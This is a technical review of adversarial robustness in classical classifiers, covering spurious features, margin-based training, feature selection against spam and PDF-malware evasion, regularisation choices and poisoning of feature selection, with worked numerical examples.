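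On real data, a maximum-margin classifier can rely on a misleading feature even when other features are enough to separate the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues divided the MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and computed 50,000 random features from each image, enough for a hyperplane to separate the two groups. They then added one spurious feature with two possible values, like two background colours, which always indicated the wrong class in the test data. The more closely this feature had followed the label in training, the less accurate the classifier was on the test data.

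The design of the task rules out several simpler explanations. The digit features were sufficient, their distribution did not change between training and testing, and within each class they were independent of the spurious feature. The spurious feature was also a single number, so the classifier was not pooling many weak features as in the Tsipras model.

### Geometric skew

In the four-point set, a weight of 1 on the reliable feature fits any number of examples. But with the digits, the weight vector needed to fit the training set grew longer as images were added. Nagarajan and colleagues treat this growth as an empirical observation. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they do not prove it.

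The growth matters because a spurious feature splits the training data into a large majority, where it agrees with the label, and a small minority, where it does not. Suppose fitting every example with the reliable features takes a weight vector of length 100, while fitting only the minority takes one of length 4. If the SVM used only the reliable features, its penalty would be ½ × 100² = 5,000.

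It could also put a weight of 1 on the spurious feature. Every majority example then gets a score of 1 for the correct class from that feature alone. Each minority example gets −1, so the reliable features have to contribute 2, and doubling the vector of length 4 achieves this. The squared length of all the weights together is 1² + 8² = 65, and the penalty is 32.5, less than a hundredth of what it was. (The calculation assumes that the minority's vector puts no majority example on the wrong side. For the digits, imposing that condition made little difference to the length.)

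The same numbers also set a minimum for the spurious feature's weight. Suppose that weight, s, is below 1. The feature then contributes at most s to any example's score, so the reliable features must contribute at least 1 − s to every example, which takes a vector of length at least 100(1 − s). But the SVM's solution cannot be longer than √65, or about 8.06, because a solution of that length exists. So s must be at least about 0.92.

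Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. Write r for the length needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all the data. For a spurious feature with values of 1 and −1, their theorem in its simplified form gives

1 − 2√r ≤ weight on the spurious feature ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 4/100 = 0.04, the lower bound on the feature's weight is 0.6. The proof also gives a stronger bound, 1 − 2√(r² + c²), where c is one over twice the longer length. This is the 0.92 found above. Flipping the feature from 1 to −1 lowers the score by twice its weight, so an example that scored 1 for the correct class falls to −0.2 or lower by the simplified bound, and to −0.84 or lower by the stronger one. Under both bounds, the classifier gets the example wrong even though the reliable features have not changed.

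For the four points, the minority and the whole set each need a weight vector of length 1, so r is 1. The upper bound then implies that the spurious feature gets no weight.

The effect also appeared in a small dataset on obesity, with features such as height, weight and habits. Nagarajan and colleagues selected 581 training examples in which using public transport agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. A maximum-margin classifier trained on these examples was right on 99.5 per cent of test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2 per cent of those where it conflicted. A classifier trained on the original data, where public transport use had almost no correlation with the label, made no test errors.

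### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can give weight to the spurious feature even on the four points. It approaches the maximum-margin classifier, but very slowly, and it starts in the wrong direction. In the first step, each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the reliable feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the spurious one, so after that step the spurious feature has 80 per cent as much weight as the reliable one.

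For the exponential loss and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly. If the features agree in a share p of the examples, then after training time t (the step size multiplied by the number of steps)

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.9, this gives:

| Training time t | Spurious weight as a share of reliable weight |
|---|---|
| Start | 80% |
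| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% |

With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps. The spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(0.9/0.1), about 1.1, and stays there while the reliable weight keeps growing roughly as ln t, so the spurious feature's share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. This slow correction of the early mistake is the statistical skew. It happens because the exponential loss has almost no slope once the examples have high scores. A stronger correlation makes the correction slower still, and with no correlation (p = 0.5) the spurious feature gets no weight.

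The weight on x₂ does limited damage here on its own. The weight on the reliable feature is always larger, so flipping x₂ from 1 to −1 does not change any decision. At t = 1,000, an attacker would have to push x₂ to about −5.8 to make the classifier reject a positive example. That could still be easy if nothing confines x₂ to its range in the training data. No value of x₂ would work against the true maximum-margin classifier.

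Nagarajan and colleagues used duplicate images to separate the effect of this skew on neural networks from that of the geometric one. They made two copies of 30,000 MNIST images, one with a spurious signal that matched the label and one with a signal that contradicted it. They then duplicated matching examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they cannot create a geometric skew. A network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the signal than one trained on the balanced set, and the same happened with CIFAR-10. Even the CIFAR-10 network trained on balanced data was not completely robust, which suggests that neural networks have further reasons for using such features.

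The two skews need different fixes. Duplicating minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes the statistical skew, and penalising large weights speeds up convergence to the maximum-margin classifier, but neither removes the geometric skew. To address it, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest scaling down the minority's scores in the objective, so that those examples become as hard to fit as the rest. This requires knowing which examples belong to the minority, and hence which feature is spurious.

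### Drops in image classifiers

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained ResNets on altered photographs. In one experiment, they drew coloured lines across CIFAR-10 images, with a different colour pattern for each of the ten classes. The pattern matched the image's class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent or more on test data without this correlation.

In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs without regard to the label. About 99.9 per cent of the training images were bluish and the rest, some 20 images, were greenish. On test images that were all greenish, accuracy fell by 20 per cent or more. A designer who looked only for correlations between colour and label would have missed this problem, because there were none. But the network could also use the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the picture in a bluish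 image and the same copy with every sign reversed in a greenish one. A classifier that had learned to recognise cats partly from this difference would then treat evidence for a cat as evidence against one.

In a third experiment, every CIFAR-10 image carried a line in one colour channel. Accuracy fell by at least 27 per cent when the line became brighter in testing, a change the researchers compare to a camera glitch. Here too the line had nothing to do with the class, but it shared a channel with a faint copy of the picture, so the network could not use the copy without being exposed to the line. When the researchers removed the copy, the brighter line did no harm. The largest drop came from an MNIST task with a whole channel of spurious pixels, each of which agreed with the label 55 or 60 per cent of the time in training. Accuracy fell to zero when all of them contradicted the label in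 testing.

These experiments change the test data but involve no attacker. An attacker who controls the spurious feature can make the same change at will, and only to the inputs that matter. The measured drops are averages over whole test sets, so they may understate what an attacker can achieve on chosen inputs. They may also overstate the danger where the feature is hard to control.

### When changing the extra feature is free

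Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) conclude more broadly, in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, that a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier non-robust, however accurate it is.

Wang and colleagues compare the classifier with an oracle, the process that determines the true labels. The oracle may be a human observer for photographs, or a virtual machine for PDF malware, which opens the file and records what it does. The virtual machine is reliable but too slow for everyday use. The oracle has its own features, and Wang and colleagues measure a change by how far it moves the input in the oracle's feature space. They call a classifier "strong-robust" if, with high probability, it gives the same label to any two inputs that are close together in that space and share a true label. They conclude in a corollary that a classifier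 cannot be strong-robust if it uses all the oracle's features and at least one more.

The argument depends on the distance measure. Suppose the oracle uses only x₁ and the classifier's score is x₁ + 0.01x₂. An input at (1, 0) scores 1. Moving x₂ to −101 lowers the score to −0.01 and changes the decision, yet the oracle's distance between the two inputs is zero because x₂ is not one of its features. An attacker can therefore move x₂ as far as needed, so even a tiny weight on x₂ makes the classifier vulnerable.

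The conclusion no longer follows if changes to x₂ count against the attacker's budget. An attacker who can move x₂ by at most 1 lowers the score only to 0.99. The same is true if x₂ records whether a word is present and can only be 0 or 1. Assuming that changes don't count against the budget is a fair approximation for the PDF keyword /Linearized, up to the limit on its count, because the keyword has no effect on what a file does, but it isn't for a feature that takes money or effort to change.

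The proof also wrongly assumes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space must have different labels. They can be far apart and still lie on the same side of the boundary. The maximum-margin classifier on the four points is a counterexample, because it has an unnecessary feature but gives it no weight, so changing that feature never changes the label. It is safer to claim only that if a linear classifier gives any weight to an irrelevant feature, and an attacker can change that feature by any amount without penalty, the attacker can force an error on any input.

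Wang and colleagues add that if the classifier and the oracle have the same features, the choice of norm does not affect strong-robustness. That result concerns whether small enough changes are harmless, not how small they must be. The norm matters a great deal for a fixed budget, as classifiers A and B showed.

### Simplicity as a rival account

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) offers a different explanation for reliance on bad features. It argues that neural networks learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and may ignore all the others. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs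 four.

In one of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, one feature was simple and the other 49 had five bands each. Any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network did no better than guessing, but shuffling the other 49 together made almost no difference.

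Networks showed the same pattern on images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. In the artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones, so the preference reduced ordinary accuracy too. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks reliably eliminated this preference.

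Shah and colleagues blame margins that are too small. The simple feature's values come within 0.1 of the class boundary, so a classifier that uses only this feature has a margin of at most 0.1. Combining it with the banded features would give a larger margin, but the networks did not do this. In the geometric skew, by contrast, the classifier uses the spurious feature because doing so increases the Euclidean margin. Increasing the margin to fix the first problem would therefore make the second worse.

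The two accounts may apply to different data. Simplicity cannot explain the MNIST result with random features, because the model was linear and both the digit features and the spurious one allowed a straight boundary. The geometric argument explains little about features that need boundaries of different shapes. The evidence for simplicity bias came at first from data in which the researchers had built the simple and complex features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even without an obvious spurious feature, when groups are the same size but one is more complex for the model than another.

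### Controlling the margin instead

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, agree with Nagarajan and colleagues that margin maximisation is at fault, but object that the earlier theory relied on models with more parameters than training examples. That theory also showed only that the spurious feature gets some weight, which does not necessarily cause errors.

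One experiment used 1,000 training examples with 300 features each. One feature equalled the label. A second, spurious feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time and took the values 10 and −10, making it ten times as large as the first. The other 298 were pure noise. A linear model trained with the logistic loss fitted all the training data. On test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time, the model was right less than 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

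A simplified version with a single conflicting training example shows how noise lets a classifier rely on the spurious feature. Using the reliable feature takes a weight of 1, which gives the weights a squared length of 1. The spurious feature can give the other 999 examples a score of 1 with a weight of only 0.1. The conflicting example has its own random pattern across the 298 noise features. Weights proportional to that pattern raise its score by about 298 units for every 17 or so by which they typically disturb another example's, so the classifier can memorise it with small weights. Even with an allowance for the largest disturbances, the total squared length is about 0.04. A new example that conflicts with the spurious feature has a different noise pattern, so the classifier gets it wrong.

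Measured by Euclidean distance, this classifier is the safer one. Its margin on the training set is about 1/√0.04 = 5, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses the reliable feature. Flipping the spurious feature from 10 to −10 is a Euclidean change of 20, much larger than either margin, so it counts as a large change under the SVM's objective. But it may be the easiest change for an attacker to make. If the designer knew how hard each feature is for an attacker to change, rescaling the features to reflect this would bring the objective closer to the real threat.

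Puli and colleagues propose a different objective. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gives every training example the same score for the correct class, while one that uses the spurious feature tends to give higher scores to the examples that agree with it. They prove that in their setup, if all the scores are equal and there are more training examples than features, all the weight must be on the reliable feature. This is because equal scores impose one equation per example, and with more equations than unknown weights and random noise in the data, only one solution remains.

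Their method, margin control, therefore penalises scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. (They call an example's score for the correct class its margin.) The hinge loss penalises only low scores. One version of margin control adds a penalty on the squared score to the logistic loss:

ln(1 + e^(−y·g(x))) + λ g(x)²

where the designer sets the constant λ. Other researchers had already proposed this penalty under the name spectral decoupling, with a different justification.

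Puli and colleagues tested it on three standard datasets. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the spurious feature is the background. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the spurious feature is mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen without those labels. Just Train Twice is an earlier remedy that trains one model to find likely exceptions and a second that gives them more weight.

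| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Squared-score penalty | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

The second figures matter more for security, since a designer who could label the groups would already know which feature an attacker might use. In those figures, the improvement is between 7 and 13 percentage points, and training takes no longer than usual. But each figure averages only two runs, and changing only the learning rate and the strength of the weight penalty moved the worst-group accuracy of standard training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both keep the scores from growing and so have an effect similar to margin control.

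Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable guide to what happens when an attacker can choose the background but not the bird. Classifiers trained with margin control still misclassify about a fifth to a third of the worst group, and the experiments did not include attackers who alter individual pixels. The method also assumes that some feature determines the label. No feature does in the Tsipras model, so equal scores would not single out the robust feature there. The uniqueness proof also fails for large neural networks because they have more parameters than training examples, so many different classifiers can give every training example the same score. Puli and colleagues combined margin control with an ordinary penalty on the weights in these experiments, and their evidence that this combination selects a good classifier is empirical.

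## Is it safer to rely on few features or on many?

Margin control helps when one feature determines the label. Spam filters and malware detectors rarely have such a feature, so their designers combine many imperfect ones and have to decide how many to keep.

The safer choice depends on whether the attacker is limited by the size of each change or by the number of features changed. Suppose a filter has ten strong features, each of which adds 0.5 on average to the score for the correct class. It could also use 90 weak ones, each of which adds 0.05. All weights are 1 and the offset is zero. A dense attacker can shift every feature by 0.2. A sparse attacker can shift any feature by 1 but must keep the number of changed features small.

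| | Ten strong features | All 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical score without an attack | 5 | 9.5 |
| Typical score after the dense attack | 3 | −10.5 |
| Features the sparse attacker must change | 6 | 10 |

The weak features give the sparse attacker much more work, but they also let the dense attacker reverse the decision. In spam filtering, it is natural to assume a sparse attacker because a spammer changes words one at a time, and much of the research there recommends using many features.

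### Counting the changes

The hardness of evasion is the smallest number of features that an attacker must change to get a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over all malicious inputs. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, which a journal first printed in 2016, write it as

S = average over malicious inputs x of c(x*, x)

where x* is the nearest input that scores below zero and c counts the changed features. (For features with more than two values, c can be another distance.) Take the earlier four-word filter, with weights of 2, 1, −1.5 and −1, and the message that scored 2 because it contained "prize" and "urgent". Removing "prize" brings the score to exactly zero, which still counts as spam, so this message takes two changes.

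Computing S means simulating an attack on every malicious input. Weight evenness requires only the classifier's weights. Zhang and colleagues trace it to Kolcz and Teo (2009) and to later work by Biggio, Fumera and Roli. The reasoning was that changing a handful of features should not be enough to alter a decision. Sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest, and let s_k be the share of the total that the k largest hold. For d features,

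E = 2/(d − 1) × (d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d))

The evenness E is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 0 when one feature has all the weight. For the four-word filter, the cumulative shares are 36, 64, 82 and 100 per cent, which gives an E of 0.79.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, apply a related idea during training, as a game against an opponent who deletes features from the inputs. For a linear classifier the worst deletion is easy to find. An opponent who can delete K features removes the K that contribute most to the correct class, so the hinge loss becomes

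max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + sum of the K largest contributions y·wᵢxᵢ)

Deleting one word from a spam message with a score of 2 lowers the score to 0 if that word contributed all of it, but only to 1.9 if 20 words contributed 0.1 each. Spreading the weight over many words therefore limits how much one deletion can lower the score. This argument covers only deletion, however, and a spammer can also add words that are typical of legitimate mail.

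The shares s_k also matter to an attacker who can change only k features and wants each change to be small. Against a linear classifier, the best plan is to move the k features with the largest weights by the same amount:

t = required fall in the score / (sum of the k largest absolute weights)

With perfectly even weights, halving k doubles t. Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for ordinary linear SVMs in *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, using a general optimisation method instead of the formula. The figures below give the average size of the largest change, as a multiple of the largest value in the example.

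| Data | Features | Attacker may change half | Attacker may change all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 150 examples | 10 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, 300 examples | 10 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Synthetic, 300 examples | 30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Sonar readings | 60 | 2.38 | 1.43 |

Restricting the attacker to half the features made the necessary changes 46 to 66 per cent larger, whereas with even weights they would have doubled. These figures are rough. For the sonar data, the method needed changes of 2.30 when it could use 54 of the 60 features. The 54 largest weights hold at least 90 per cent of the total, so by the formula, changes of 1.43/0.9, or 1.59, would have been enough. An attack also counts as successful in the paper once an example reaches the margin, where its score for the correct class is 1. Pushing the example across the boundary, so that it is misclassified, would take larger changes.

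### Words outside the feature set

Designers usually reduce the number of features to save computing time and avoid overfitting. Li and Vorobeychik (2014) argue in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that this gives attackers a way to evade the classifier. Suppose "prize" and "award" both indicate spam, and the designer keeps only "prize" because it is slightly more common. A spammer can then write "award" instead, which preserves the message's meaning but lowers its spam score by the full weight of "prize". If the filter had kept both words with equal weights, the swap would not have changed the score.

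In feature cross-substitution, an attacker replaces a feature the classifier checks with an equivalent one it doesn't check. In email, the replacement can be a synonym or an altered spelling, such as a zero in place of the letter "o". The attack also works outside email. Several Unix commands can copy a file, so a detector trained on one of them will miss the others.

Li and Vorobeychik simulate an attacker who starts from an ideal message, the one a spammer would send if there were no filter, and incurs a penalty for changing it. An earlier model by Lowd and Meek calculates this penalty by adding up the changes to all features, each multiplied by its importance to the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik instead group features that can stand in for one another into equivalence classes, and count only the substitution with the lowest penalty within a class. The attacker may send only a limited number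 of test messages to the filter. If the penalty for the best evasion found is still too high, the attacker sends the ideal message unchanged, because a heavily altered one would no longer serve its purpose.

On emails from the Enron corpus, substitution made evasion considerably easier than the earlier cost model implied, and larger classes made it easier still. A designer who tests a filter only against the earlier model will therefore overestimate the filter's security.

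To see how feature reduction affects errors, they ranked features by how much their frequency differed between the two classes and kept the top n. They used three datasets:

- Enron: 3,172 training emails, half of them spam, with n between 5 and 1,000.
- Ling-spam: 1,158 training emails, one in six of them spam, with n between 5 and 500.
- Internet advertisements: 476 training examples, four in five of them advertisements, with n between 5 and 200.

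They trained naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary and a neural network on each. The error was typically lowest at some moderate n without an attacker, but the best n tended to be larger when there was one. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors, and substitution could make this worse. In these experiments, evasion was a third source of error, in addition to the textbook two of a model too simple to fit the data and one that fits its noise, and it grew as the designer removed features.

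The simplest remedy proposed is to learn on the equivalence classes. Each class becomes one feature, which records whether any of its members occurs in the message or how often they occur in total, so swapping "prize" for "award" doesn't change the feature's value. On the Enron data, this remedy often beat two versions of an established method that trains against a simulated attacker. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even an ordinary SVM made few errors. The remedy also depends on the designer's list of substitutes, so a spammer can still use a spelling that is missing from the list.

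The other remedy makes the attacker's best response part of the training objective. (Game-theoretic training of this kind has its own costs.) The designer moves first, the simulated attackers respond, and the algorithm minimises

α × (hinge loss on legitimate mail) + (1 − α) × (hinge loss on spam after evasion) + λ‖w‖₁

where α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the method replaces the spam messages with 100 representative ones and alternates between training the filter and adding new attacks on it. It made fewer errors than all the alternatives in every case they evaluated. The evaluation used the same kind of attacker as the training, though, which favours this method.

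The 1-norm penalty in that objective pushes weights towards zero, so it favours few features. Yet as Li and Vorobeychik allowed the attacker more test messages, the trained filters used more features, because doing so reduced the loss under attack.

### Choosing features with the attack in mind

If a designer has to reduce the number of features anyway, perhaps to run a filter on a phone, it is possible to take security into account when choosing them. Zhang and colleagues pick the set θ of m features that maximises

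G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G is the accuracy on unmodified data, S is the hardness of evasion and λ sets the balance. Trying every set would take too long, so they adapt two standard shortcuts. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step it tries adding each remaining feature, trains a classifier, measures its accuracy on held-out data and simulates attacks on it. It keeps the feature that gives the highest combined value and then repeats the process. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes them one at a time in the same way.

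The test used forward selection with a linear SVM on 75,419 emails. A preliminary selection cut more than 20,000 words to 500, from which the ordinary and security-aware methods each chose sets of various sizes. The SVM trained on 2,500 emails, and the simulated spammers could change up to 20 words per message. λ was set so that the share of spam caught without an attack fell by at most 1 per cent, with a threshold that wrongly blocked 1 per cent of legitimate mail.

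Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. Under attack, the security-aware method caught significantly more spam at all four set sizes with full reported curves (100, 200, 300 and 400 words), whether or not the attacker knew the trained weights. But an attacker who knew only which words the filter used could train a substitute on 500 emails and still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

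The PDF malware experiment used backward elimination, an SVM with a curved boundary and 114 keyword counts as features. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The security-aware method again did better on average, but the results varied much more between runs. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge, but most were significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features when the attacker's knowledge was limited.

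The method improved security here mainly by choosing keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts, but can add keywords typical of legitimate files, such as /Linearized, to make a malicious file look legitimate. Two sets of 46 keywords can therefore differ a great deal in security.

The same paper compared the two measures of security. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on different samples of 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest that evenness fails because it does not depend on the data. Perfectly even weights offer little protection if most spam scores only just above zero, and uneven weights may be safe if most spam scores far above it. This result weakens the case for spreading weight evenly, at least when the designer checks only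 evenness. Hardness of evasion predicts security better but takes much longer to compute, since every candidate feature set requires new training and new attacks.

### What a regulariser protects against

Demontis and colleagues used a theorem about SVMs to connect the penalty on the weights to the attacker's norm. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove it for training data that no hyperplane separates. Suppose an adversary may change all the training examples, subject to one shared budget c:

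‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c

Then the largest hinge loss that the adversary can cause is exactly

c‖w‖_dual + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where ‖w‖_dual measures the weights in the norm dual to the adversary's. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as ordinary training with that penalty. The standard SVM penalises the squared Euclidean length of the weights instead, but this only changes the value of the constant that sets the balance.

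A change of size ‖δᵢ‖ lowers an example's score for the correct class by at most ‖w‖_dual × ‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls. So the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖_dual. Because no hyperplane separates the data, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, whatever the weights are. The hinge loss for that example rises by exactly as much as its score falls, so the adversary can reach the limit by using the whole budget c on it.

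The shared budget makes this a weak guarantee against evasion. With 1,000 training emails and c = 10, the adversary can move one email by 10 or all of them by 0.01. A spammer who can move one message by 10 can usually move every other message as far. Separate budgets for each example therefore describe spam better, though Xu and colleagues consider them too conservative because they would allow a total change of 10,000 here. Their objection is fair if the changes are random noise. Adversarial training uses separate budgets and puts the attacker's term inside each example's loss, so an email far enough on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the loss.

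A designer could raise c to 10,000 to account for the spammer. The objective would then penalise the weights as if every email were close enough to the boundary for the attack to matter, which may reduce accuracy more than necessary.

Xu and colleagues also propose choosing the norm by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and checking in which directions the two differ. This would measure natural variation well but would reveal little about a spammer whose messages are not yet in the data.

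Demontis and colleagues tested what the choice of norm does in practice. They combined the hinge loss with five regularisers. Three penalise the largest absolute weight (the ∞-norm SVM), the Euclidean length (the standard SVM) and the sum of absolute weights (the 1-norm SVM). The elastic net mixes the last two. They also proposed an octagonal regulariser, which mixes the other pair:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖_∞

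The ∞-norm penalty tends to make all the weights equal in size, so it gives no zeros, while the 1-norm penalty gives many. Zeros save memory and processing time, and a smaller ρ in the octagonal penalty gives more of them. This penalty is 1 for classifier A, which has one weight of 1, and 10 − 9.9ρ for classifier B, which has 100 weights of 0.1. It is therefore lower for the single feature when ρ is below about 0.91 and lower for the even spread when ρ is above that.

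For the spam and PDF data, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, trained on half, and attacked the malicious examples in the other half. They repeated this five times. Under these sparse attacks, the ∞-norm SVM lost the least performance as the number of changed features grew, as the theory predicts for an attacker with a 1-norm budget. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. They chose each SVM's settings for even weights and sparsity as well as accuracy, so a designer who tunes for accuracy alone may get different results.

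They used a simpler measure of evenness, ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖_∞), which is 0.69 for the four-word filter. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM scored lower on this measure than the standard one, although it withstood the attack better. The attacker in that test could only add keywords, while the measure counts every weight, including those an attacker could exploit only by removing keywords. This result agrees with the lack of correlation that Zhang and colleagues found.

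There is less evidence about dense attacks. Demontis and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 9 to make each of the five SVMs classify it as an 8. The sparse attacker had a total budget of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. The dense attacker had a Euclidean budget of 250, which is about 9 grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over the image. The ∞-norm and octagonal SVMs resisted the sparse attack better, while the standard and elastic-net SVMs resisted the dense one better. This pattern was expected, but it comes from one image. Demontis and colleagues did not test an attack with an ∞-norm budget, against which the 1-norm SVM should do best.

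### When every feature can move

In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) tested an attacker of that last kind against three classifiers trained to tell handwritten threes from eights: a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary and a neural network. The attacker could change every pixel, but only by up to a set percentage of its value, with a maximum of 50 per cent. Without an attack, the linear SVM was wrong about 3 per cent of the time and the other two about 1 per cent.

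When the classifier used all 784 pixels, the attacks changed many pixels near the edges of the image, which help little in identifying the digit. Such pixels hardly vary in ordinary use. The classifier may still give them weight, because together they add nearly the same amount to every score and the offset compensates for it. An attacker can then change the score by making these pixels vary.

Removing the pixels that hardly vary left 298 pixels and barely changed the error rates under attack. The researchers then removed pixels with low mutual information, meaning those whose values reveal little about which digit the image shows. This left only 17 pixels, and errors under attack fell substantially. The linear SVM was slightly less accurate than the other two without an attack but resisted strong attacks better.

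These results agree with the test by Tsipras and colleagues on fives and sevens, in which classifiers trained on a few well-correlated pixels were more robust. They also agree with the opening example, in which an extra feature helps the dense attacker only if it adds less to the score, on average, than the attacker can subtract by changing it.

Even with seventeen good pixels, the classifier was far from safe. At the largest attack budget, its error rate rose from 6 to 55 per cent for eights and from 3.4 to 93 per cent for threes. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the difference to the threes resembling one another more closely, so that a change of a given size moved them further from the usual range of their class. A feature that varies a lot overall and separates the classes well can therefore still be easy to exploit for one of them.

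Their attack tried random changes to one pixel at a time and kept those that moved the score in the right direction. A more careful search might have caused more errors, particularly in the neural network. The experiment also covered only one pair of digits. The researchers expect the lessons to apply to malware and network intrusion but did not test this.

### Tampering with the selection

So far the attacker has had to accept the features the designer selected, but an attacker who can add examples to the training data can influence that selection. This is a realistic threat when a system learns from user feedback, or from malware that its operators collect by leaving machines exposed on the internet.

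Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied three linear methods that select features as part of training. All three minimise the squared difference between score and label plus a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalises the sum of absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the squared Euclidean length of the weight vector, which keeps nearly all features but lets the designer rank them by weight. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

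LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net were each trained on 300 PDF files, using the usual 114 keyword counts, and tested on 5,000 others. The simulated attacker added training files whose features an algorithm had adjusted to maximise the trained classifier's error. Without poisoning, all three methods made very few errors. With 75 poisoned files, a fifth of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rate rose from 2 to 20 per cent. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage.

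The selected features changed long before that. To measure this, the researchers compared the k highest-ranked features with and without poisoning. If the two sets have r features in common out of d available, the stability index is

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

The index is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for sets that overlap only by chance. Two random sets of 30 features, chosen from 114 keywords, share about eight. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero when less than 5 per cent of the training data (fewer than 16 files) was poisoned.

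Xiao and colleagues' attack aimed to maximise the error, and the index shows that the features selected under attack bore little relation to the original ones. This is weaker than their conclusion that the attacker can control the selection almost at will. They suggest that an attacker could get a particular set selected, such as keywords that are easy to add later, but they did not test this.

Ridge regression kept the most stable ranking. The researchers suggest this is because it spreads weight over more features, so a single training file has less influence on each. The 1-norm penalty, which designers often regard as a source of robustness, does protect against random noise, because using fewer features makes the model less sensitive to chance variation in the training sample. This advantage does not apply to poisoned files, because they all push in a direction the attacker has chosen.

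It is less clear how much the attacker must know. In the PDF experiment, an attacker with 300 similar files did about as much damage as one who had the actual training data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that the difference can be large. It constructs a LASSO problem in which the training data nearly always contain one "unstable" feature, which LASSO would select only if a few poisoned examples were added. An attacker who can see the data can find and exploit this feature, but one who cannot will, with high probability, fail to change which features LASSO selects. The theorem does not show that such problems are common, and the PDF experiment was evidently not one of them.

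### Guessing the attacker's cost

For spam, many features are probably safer than few, since the experiments with words and keywords all involve an attacker who changes a limited number of them. For images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, a small set of strong features is safer. In both cases the designer relies on a guess about which changes are hard for the attacker, and a guess that is broadly right can still be wrong in detail. For example, a filter that counts changed words treats every change as equally hard, but replacing a word with a synonym may take the spammer no effort.

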